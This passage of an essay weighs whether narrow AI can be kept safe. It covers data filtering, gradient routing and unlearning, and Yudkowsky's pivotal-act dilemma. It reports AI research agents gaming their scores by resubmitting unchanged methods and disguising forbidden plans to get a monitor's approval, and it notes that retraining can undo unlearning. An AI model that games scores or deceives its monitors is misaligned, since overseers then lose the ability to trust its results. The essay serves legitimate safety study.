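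Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI considers 100 designs, of which 20 are good, and that 18 of the good ones look good to the city's planners. Without a model of humans, 4 of the 80 bad designs also look good by chance, so 18 of the 22 designs that pass inspection are good, or 82 per cent. If a model of humans lets the AI make 40 of the bad designs look good, the figure drops to 18 out of 58, or 31 per cent, even though the planners are as careful as before.

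Removing the human model reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. When a design fails inspection, the developers will change the system and try again. Over many rounds, they may end up selecting a system whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it happens only between versions of the system, not every time the system looks for an answer.

They also worry about bugs. A bug that reversed the aim of a system that solves abstract puzzles would make it fail at puzzles, but the same bug in a system with an accurate model of what people want might make it pursue what people want least. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", since a system that can predict how someone will respond only needs to search for something that produces the response it is after.

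In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a similar idea called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal computations to check that they involved no other subjects.

The main objection is that people need to supervise the system. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant and Rohin Shah discuss this trade-off. In Shah's summary, an AI that has learned little about humans is less likely to trick them into launching nuclear weapons. But if people oversee how the AI thinks, it will probably learn about them to satisfy them, so keeping it ignorant means giving up oversight that might have made it much safer. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to include a model of humans, because they should make it very accurate if it is worth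 having and leave it out altogether if it is dangerous.

### Would training teach it about people anyway?

Yudkowsky had said that an AI could "perhaps" design nanosystems without superhuman skill at manipulating people, "but not by default". Ngo suggested predicting what training would do by comparing the extra reward the system would get from starting to model humans with the extra reward from becoming a better engineer.

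Training could leave a system ignorant of people for a long time and begin to teach it about them only when it is already a strong engineer. Suppose people score its designs, and a given amount of learning about these judges adds 2 points (the numbers here are invented). At first, the same amount of learning about engineering adds 20 points, so training mostly improves the engineering. Once the system is so good that more engineering adds only 1 point, learning about the judges adds twice as much. If an accurate simulator scored the designs instead, knowing about people would add nothing.

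Yudkowsky replied with his example of nuclear power, an ability that came with genes natural selection favoured for other reasons. Ngo again pointed to the genomic bottleneck. Ngo's measure covers what training rewards directly, so if Yudkowsky is right, it misses abilities that come with engineering skill without extra training.

Yudkowsky considered an AI that designs nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, using specialised learning abilities and no general one. He pointed out that no animal has evolved to smelt iron and make itself claws, however useful they would be, which suggests that specialised abilities don't extend very far. He admitted that this kind of argument isn't generally reliable, since no animal plays chess either, yet narrow programs play it superbly. He also thought that if designing nanosystems turned out to be the same kind of problem as predicting protein shapes,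 people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't expect that, but listed it among the more plausible lucky outcomes that anyone could name in advance.

Ngo's comparison doesn't apply to an engineer that starts as a language model, because pretraining has already taught it a great deal about people.

### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers can remove documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They filtered out some biology topics that researchers use as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

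The simplest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In one version, a small classifier checked the documents the list had caught in the data for the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them, so a filter that only looks for words discards a lot of harmless text. The full filtering process used less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

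The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering hardly changed their scores on school and college biology or on general knowledge.

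The gap also survived later training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics, and the models still showed substantial resistance to learning them. This training ran for 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred. But 300 million tokens is only about one eighteen-hundredth of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much. The models were also weaker than others of their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to carry out a project.

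*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered training data by word and phrase instead of by document. It tried to keep models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology. A classifier marked medical words and phrases based on the text before and after them, because "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the marked words stayed in the text, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. In a stricter version, a blank replaced them.

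With the stricter version, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than unfiltered models on biology, and as well as them on other subjects. Their answers to common health questions scored at least ten times lower for correctness than an unfiltered model's, and one answer said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

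The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model knows, not how much more training it needs to learn medicine. A model that already knows English, chemistry and biology should learn medicine much faster than one that starts from nothing. Rathi and Radford found that larger models had a wider gap in medical knowledge but needed less retraining to close it, as a share of their original training.

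When Rathi and Radford taught the models to decline health questions, the strictly filtered model surprisingly declined about twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it still answered ordinary requests. They think this is because it only had to distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily let such a model discuss one part of the filtered subject and not another.

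### Storing a subject separately, or erasing it later

Filtering depends on the classifier finding the unwanted text. Another approach trains on everything but controls which part of the network learns each subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by blocking some of the signals that adjust the network during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a later version, which works like this:

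1. The developer sets some parameters aside for the unwanted subject.
2. When the network trains on a document about that subject, only those parameters change.
3. When it trains on anything else, those parameters are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
4. At the end of training, the developer sets them all to zero.

The original method blocked signals passing through the network's activations. This disturbed how other parameters learned and still let some unwanted information into them. The later version blocks changes to the parameters themselves.

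Rathi and Radford think methods like these might work better when labels are imperfect. If a filter misses a medical paper, the whole network learns from it. If the network has a separate part for medicine, the missed paper may mostly affect that part, which the developer will delete anyway.

In either case, only knowledge specific to the unwanted subject disappears. Statistics is useful in both medicine and bridge design, so a network will learn it from engineering papers even if it never sees a medical one. If Yudkowsky is right about shared subproblems, the network will also learn to form hypotheses and plan experiments. The developer would then have removed the medical facts but left most of the abilities needed to work with them.

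Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Rathi and Radford tested a leading method called RMU, which pushes the model's internal response to medical text towards a random pattern while preserving its response to other text. At first, their RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. But it improved almost as soon as it was trained on medical text again, and at the largest size it caught up with an ordinary model after one-thirteenth of the training that the strictly filtered model needed. Similarly, when Michaud and colleagues tried to remove a skill by pruning, a little retraining often restored part of it. A model's poor performance at a skill is evidently not a reliable guide to how much training it would need to acquire that skill.

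O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with another kind of unlearning, called circuit-breaking, which scrambles how a finished model processes a subject. The two did about equally well on direct questions but failed under different conditions:

| What happened next | Filtered model | Model with circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| More training on the missing topics | gap largely survived | gap closed much sooner |
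| More training on unrelated text | gap survived | gap closed quickly |
| The prompt contained the answer | model used it | model mostly failed to use it |
| More training, and the answer in the prompt | gap closed | gap closed |

Circuit-breaking makes a model bad at using information about a subject, wherever the information comes from, but the underlying knowledge stays in the model and can be recovered. Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning the subject in the first place, though it can still understand what someone tells it. A model with both safeguards did best overall, but none of the models held up when they were retrained and also given the answer in the prompt.

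### People are harder to leave out than medicine

These experiments removed technical subjects and did not target knowledge of people. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies like writing abusively, which don't depend on particular facts. Other researchers found that filtering abusive text out of training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues also showed that a few thousand examples of insecure code can give a model a malicious tendency that has little to do with code.

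Skill at manipulation depends on knowledge that is spread across many of the documents a model learns from. A model can learn about vanity from novels, about what reassures people from advertisements, and about what annoys them from bug reports. Deleting the psychology textbooks would leave most of that knowledge in place.

A model can learn something about a subject that rarely appears in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French, yet it learned some basic French. Nearly every long document contains more information about people than those documents did about French.

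Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a model trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to learn about humans than one trained on human writing and video. AlphaFold shows that a system can be very good at a scientific task without any knowledge of psychology. But a developer who gives up human writing also gives up the general model's large advantage in fields that have no simulator or archive. A developer could compromise by removing only the passages about people from scientific papers, as Rathi and Radford did with medical content. That might work for papers on metal alloys, but it would leave very little of a paper on hospital design.

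The engineering problems can also reveal facts about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that the transit problem is about moving humans, and that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. A city's hourly passenger numbers show roughly when its inhabitants sleep, one of the facts a system would need to think of the telephone call. The AI's designer can withhold such data, but the AI might then schedule trains at the wrong times.

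### Missing facts and missing ability

A good engineer often has to learn things mid-job, such as how an unfamiliar material behaves in salt water. An AI that can do this may also be able to learn a subject that its developer left out. Leaving the subject out would then protect people only until the system has a reason and an opportunity to learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple case of this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the questions were hard for anyone but an expert. When the prompt included the right summary, the filtered models did well. They could still read and apply information about biology, even though they had learned none of these facts.

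The test was much easier than learning a subject on the job, because each question needed only one passage, which someone had already found. Small error rates compound here, as they do in long tasks. If a project needs 50 unfamiliar facts, a system that gets each one right 95 per cent of the time gets them all right in about 8 per cent of its attempts, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time does so in about 95 per cent. The same gap in the training data therefore gives less protection as the system gets better at learning, which is usually what a developer who wants a stronger engineer is trying to improve.

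Rathi and Radford raise the same worry about scale. Filtering became more effective as their models grew, but they think the trend could reverse once models can learn a subject from a few documents that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples found with a search tool. Their largest model was far too small to show whether this happens.

Even then, they argue, filtering would be useful. A model that wasn't trained on a subject has to look things up and reason at length to answer a dangerous question, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect than if the model could answer at once. This works only if the model's reasoning is visible and a person or program checks it in time.

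How reassuring this is depends on who might misuse the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find some harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. That is a fair answer to concerns about malicious users, but it doesn't address the concern that the system itself might misuse the information, as in the telephone example, because that doesn't require a malicious user.

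A company that runs a model on its own computers can also restrict what the model reads. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. An engineering model trained on filtered data and given only a fixed library of materials science would have a real gap, because it would neither know the missing subject nor have any easy way to look it up. With an open internet connection, the same model might close the gap in an afternoon. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, whoever downloads them decides what the model can read.

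## Would systems kept narrow be useful enough?

Keeping an AI narrow also takes away some of its uses. A developer who filters out medicine can't sell the model to hospitals, and one who cuts off the internet gets an AI engineer that can't look anything up. How much this matters depends on what people want the AI to do. A narrow system may be enough to design better batteries. Yudkowsky has a much more demanding use in mind and doubts that any safe system could manage it.

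### A very safe rock

In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that once general AI exists and can become dangerously superhuman, the best case is a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. Those groups could agree not to make it more powerful. Before the period ends, he said, someone has to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

He calls a use of AI large enough to do this a pivotal act. His usual example is an AI that builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the kind of chip that developers use to train AI. He doesn't plan to do this, and he thinks other acts would be easier to carry out safely. He uses the example only to show how much power he thinks a pivotal act needs. He argued that if people could do something equally effective without superhuman AI, they could do it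 today, and he knows of no such thing.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes to stay safe by keeping AI weak or narrow. A system weak enough to be safe can't stop other developers, so the danger remains. Yudkowsky asked Ngo what anyone would do with an AI scientist that soon loses track of its work, and said that if a rock could save the world, "I can build you a very safe rock." Yudkowsky thinks that any system able to stop other developers is no longer far from the abilities that make AI dangerous.

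The dilemma is a claim about particular tasks, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky described a possible one, in which aliens promise to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. Developers could try to build the kind of shallow theorem prover that he considers less dangerous. He wasn't sure this would work, but said that if a real pivotal act needed only proofs that nobody needed explained, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He said much the same about a pivotal act that needed only superb pattern recognition.

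AI has since produced machine-checked solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics, but none of those theorems would stop a reckless developer. Perhaps the most relevant kind of proof is one showing that a piece of software has no security flaws of a certain kind, which could protect computers from an AI but wouldn't prevent anyone from building one.

### Does one act have to settle it?

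Ngo objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default". If only a decisive act counts, anything that just improves the odds looks like failure. He was unsure how governments would behave and how much time would pass between roughly human-level AI and world-ending AI. Yudkowsky expected less than five years. Ngo expected people to use the first roughly human-level systems to create great wealth and advance science, while the world began to take the danger much more seriously.

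Ngo suggested two pivotal acts that look less dramatic. AI could help monitor every serious AI project closely enough that the United States and China could work together without each worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger that would persuade the most important decision-makers to hold back progress.

Yudkowsky replied that countries wouldn't accept strict monitoring, and that the monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He added that the proposal depended little on AI, so people could already try it if it were possible. On persuasion, he said that sufficiently compelling arguments amount to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to try to make safe.

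That worry is fair for arguments but less so for demonstrations, which can convince people even when the AI has no skill at persuasion. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was alarming without any AI having to argue that it was. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also thinks that automated research could be valuable for producing evidence of danger, even if it never makes superintelligence safe.

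Another advantage of monitoring is that people do most of the preventive work, so the AI doesn't need dangerous abilities. The draft treaty from Yudkowsky's own institute relies on human inspectors.

Under such a treaty, or under Aguirre's proposed laws, a narrow AI would only have to be useful in ordinary ways. AlphaFold saves biologists a great deal of work, though it doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI. People who value narrow systems for this reason don't have to answer Yudkowsky's dilemma, because they aren't asking AI to prevent a disaster. But they still need someone else to prevent one, since a safe protein model offers no protection from another company's unsafe general model.

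### Could AI do the safety research?

Ngo first suggested that AI could make faster progress than people on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yudkowsky preferred to have AI design nanosystems, because alignment research would involve both writing AI code and modelling human psychology. He also called using AI for alignment research a chicken-and-egg problem, since an AI that people can trust to build a safe AI must already be safe.

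A reader who commented on the dialogue disagreed that the plan was certain to fail. Both the reader and Yudkowsky thought that people could usefully work on alignment today but could not usefully attempt a pivotal act. The reader concluded that alignment research must take less ability than a pivotal act, so there is some range of ability in which an AI could do the research better than people but couldn't perform the act. The reader admitted that this range might be so narrow that AI would pass through it very quickly.

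This argument shows that the range exists, but not that systems within it are safe. An AI that couldn't stop every other developer might still be able to do enormous harm. The reader also thought that safeguards often make a system less capable. If so, an unrestricted AI could become able to cause a disaster before a safeguarded one is able to prevent it, which would make earlier help with research more valuable.

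Even a short period could be enough for a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it lasts six months and a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person. Together they would do 5,000 person-years of research. But the copies might all make the same mistakes, and the company could use them to make AI more powerful instead.

### How much of it is like theorem proving?

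Ngo described alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't, except in the sense that it has some science in it. They may have had different parts of the field in mind, and Carlsmith's essay divides research by how people can tell whether it is good:

- In "number-go-up" research, a score improves or it doesn't. A researcher might try to reduce how often a model flatters its users.
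- In normal science, people judge experiments and explanations, and can test them with further experiments. Carlsmith's examples include Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code.
- In conceptual research, people can only think about the answer and argue about it. For example, they may have to decide whether a plan for controlling superintelligence has overlooked a danger, before they can safely test it.

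Theorem proving is most like number-go-up research because a computer can check a formal proof. Carlsmith is also fairly optimistic about automating experiments on AI models, because researchers can run the experiments at computer speed and look directly inside the network, which biologists can't do with a brain.

He is more worried about conceptual research, because people often still disagree about it after years of argument. He cites Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists, who have long debated AI risk, couldn't decide in ten years whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In Yudkowsky's view, both men were honest, whereas an AI might be lying.

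Carlsmith also partly agrees with Yudkowsky about dangerous subjects. Alignment research can involve human psychology, game theory and computer security, and he counts this in favour of plans that use AI only for narrower sciences. But the leading models have already learned about these subjects in pretraining, so he considers the extra risk of using them for alignment research worth taking. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a model that hadn't been trained on the material.

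He doubts that each AI system doing research needs to be a fully fledged agent. The field's goal may be decades away, but one system could analyse part of a network without pursuing that goal or knowing much about its own situation. This is close to Ngo's view that a system can have understanding without agency.

### Ten failures and a scoreboard

The clearest test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, AI agents tried to fix ten known problems in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and power seeking. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a general model from Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was a fellow.

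For each problem, the experiment went like this:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote the code for it. A separate monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked that they weren't using test data or copying a stronger model's answers.
3. An approved method had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the small model.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and rejected it if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
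5. The agents read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40 to 70 per cent has made half of the possible improvement, a share of 0.5. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is a root of their product. An agent couldn't succeed by ignoring one of the tests, because shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.

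For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost every comparison, these methods reduced the bad behaviour in longer conversations that another AI had designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair because the people submitted their ideas without seeing results, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of so many attempts is also likely to have scored well partly by luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would typically score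 about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The price difference is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The agents mostly refined published methods. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent trained the model on better answers it had written itself, an approach based on earlier work. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research, the score on that problem fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they tried this only once. This research is useful, but it is far from working out what a safe superintelligence would be like.

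In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 per cent on a safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. People would want this kind of help from an automated researcher, since a weaker model improved a stronger one. But the early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit.

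### What the scoreboard left out

People chose the ten problems and checked that the tests measured them properly. The agents didn't have to discover an unknown danger or decide whether a model that passes every test is safe. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, and they note that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days.

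The experiment partly supports Yudkowsky's description of alignment research. The agents had to write AI code, since every method was a training program. They didn't need a detailed model of human psychology, but some did think about how to deceive their overseer. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it.

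None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, and the researchers don't think the agents tried hard to avoid detection. An agent that hid its intentions better might not have been caught, so the true rate could be higher than 2.4 per cent.

More capable agents could also mislead people without meaning to. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice, which would leave developers confident that a dangerous system was safe. If the research fails to find a solution, developers at least know that they don't have one.

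Suppose a safety assessment depends on 20 judgements, each with a 2 per cent chance of an unnoticed error (these numbers are invented). The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces this to about 18 per cent. A thousand reviewers who all miss the same errors would do no better than one reviewer, which is a particular problem when they are copies of the same model.

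One LessWrong reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that making AI more capable may always be easier to automate than making it safe. A company can see whether a more capable AI earns more money, and it can try again after a failure. But it has to rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether an AI is safe, and it may not be able to try again if that judgement is wrong.

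Carlsmith shares much of this concern. He hopes that AI can first do a lot of experimental research on how to check conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. Or they could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI helps people find them. These are good tests, but people who get better at finding planted mistakes may still miss the kinds that nobody has thought of.

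Some parts of alignment research are therefore enough like theorem proving that AI can already do them. But a strong general model did this work, so it is not yet an example of a narrow system escaping Yudkowsky's dilemma.

### The same distances, opposite policies

Suppose two people agree about how close every pair of abilities is. Both think that narrow systems for designing drugs and batteries are safe. They also agree that an AI strong enough to prevent others from causing a disaster has a 30 per cent chance of causing one itself, and that if it doesn't, the danger is over. They disagree only about the chance that somebody will cause a disaster in any given year if nobody builds that AI, which one puts at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent.

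If people build only narrow systems, the chance of getting through the next 20 years is:

at 1 per cent a year: 0.99^20 ≈ 82 per cent

at 30 per cent a year: 0.70^20 ≈ 0.08 per cent

Building the stronger AI gives a 70 per cent chance in either case. The first person should therefore keep AI narrow, while the second should build the stronger AI. A third person might agree that the risk is 30 per cent a year but think a treaty could cut it to 1 per cent. That person should want the treaty and narrow AI. Someone who thinks the stronger AI would almost certainly cause a disaster should also want a treaty, even one with only a modest chance of working.

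People who agree on all these probabilities can still want different things. A patient who will die within five years without a new drug has less reason than a healthy child to accept a slower search for cures in return for a safer world in 20 years.
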